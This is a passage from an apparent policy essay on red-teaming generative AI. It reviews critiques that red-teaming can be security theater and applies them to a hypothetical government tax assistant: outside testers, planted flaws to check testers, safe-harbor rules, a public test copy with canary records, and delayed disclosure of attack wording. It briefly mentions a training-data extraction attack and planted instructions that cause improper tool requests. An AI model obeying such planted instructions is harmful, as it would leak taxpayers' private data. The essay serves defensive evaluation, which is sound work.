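Feffer and his colleagues examined six well-known red-teaming exercises on generative AI, mostly by the companies that built the models. All six found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Public accounts often left out what the developers had fixed. The goals were often vague, and testers with little time sometimes returned to whatever attack was easiest. They conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that because a company can choose which threats to test, it can point to red-teaming whenever the public worries about AI.

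The six cases are a small, old and unsystematic sample, as Feffer and colleagues partly acknowledge. Companies may have done more in private than they disclosed. A developer can reasonably release a model after a red team finds problems if it has fixed the serious ones. In every case, red-teaming found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which is a good reason to keep doing it.

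Three of the critics, Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, went on to co-write the 2025 paper that recommends rules of engagement, explicit threat profiles and clear duties for both sides. Microsoft's reply to sceptics is more modest about what testing can achieve. It argues that no system is completely secure, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. That aim is sensible for an assistant that only writes text, but when an assistant can read tax records, a determined thief may value a single return at more than it would cost to beat any filter, so the agency still needs the permission check.

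The criticism is valid for any red-teaming whose result can't change a decision. A tax assistant is easier to test well than the general-purpose models in the six cases, because hardly anyone disputes that a stranger's tax balance is private, while people disagree about what counts as offensive text. Researchers have concentrated on the disputed kind of harm. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt with risks that people define differently, and 19 dealt with risks that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaks of private information.

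Launch conditions answer part of the criticism, but they don't show that the testers were skilled. A weak team can make 3,000 feeble attempts, meet every condition and give an official a result to cite as proof of safety. One check is to plant a few known flaws in the test copy without telling the team. If the team misses most of them, its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

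### Outside testers and what to publish

Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as evaluation by a third party. Outsiders have less reason to protect the launch date, but they often lack the power to stop a launch. Employees may hesitate to recommend a delay. Feffer and colleagues suggest that using both could help. For the tax assistant, employees who know the account system could run the permission tests with an outside security firm, and tax specialists and ordinary taxpayers could help test the assistant's advice. The results should go to an official who does not run the payment service. A federal agency could also ask CISA for help, since it was already receiving requests to test LLMs when Spring and Bawa wrote their post.

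*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organizations that build generative AI, lists limited collaboration among experts, testers and users as an unresolved problem. On this red team, the security specialist who finds an odd tool request and the tax specialist who finds a wrong penalty should read each other's reports, since one planted instruction could have caused both.

People the agency hasn't hired will also test the assistant, and those who do so in good faith still take a legal risk. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect such researchers. Feffer and colleagues report that after researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, OpenAI made the attack harder and changed its terms to forbid it.

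The agency could publish a policy that promises not to pursue researchers who stay within stated limits, stop as soon as they see someone else's data, and report privately. That promise wouldn't bind the company that supplies the model, so the contract should require the company to make the same one. Inviting strangers to attack live tax accounts would still be reckless, so it would be better to offer a public version of the test copy, with invented taxpayers and a reward for anyone who reaches a canary record. Researchers could attack it freely without touching a real return. Criminals could practice on it too, but they can already practice on the real assistant through their own accounts.

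The agency then has to decide how much of its testing to disclose. Feffer and colleagues ask that a report cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the organization did to reduce the risks, and which other evaluations it carried out. OWASP AI Exchange would add the threats that nobody tested. An agency could say, for example, that eight people made 3,000 attempts in English and Spanish over six weeks, that the model made 41 improper requests and the server refused them all, and that nobody tested Vietnamese. Of these details, only the untested language might help an attacker much, which is a good reason to test Vietnamese before publishing.

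The wording of successful attacks needs different treatment, because many weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix and an attack may keep working long after the agency reports it. Sinha and colleagues say that such flaws may need to stay secret longer and involve coordination among more organizations. They also want the host to allow publication after a grace period, because without a deadline an agency can hide an embarrassing flaw forever. Ninety days might suit a flaw in the server's code. For a weakness in the model, the agency could describe the kind of attack after 90 days but withhold the exact text.

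Vendors and other agencies need the details sooner. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. CISA has published a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security information, and the UK's AI Security Institute has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. If an attack gets the tax assistant to draft a fraudulent payment plan, a benefits agency that uses the same model should be told that week, so it can prepare before someone tries the attack on a pension.
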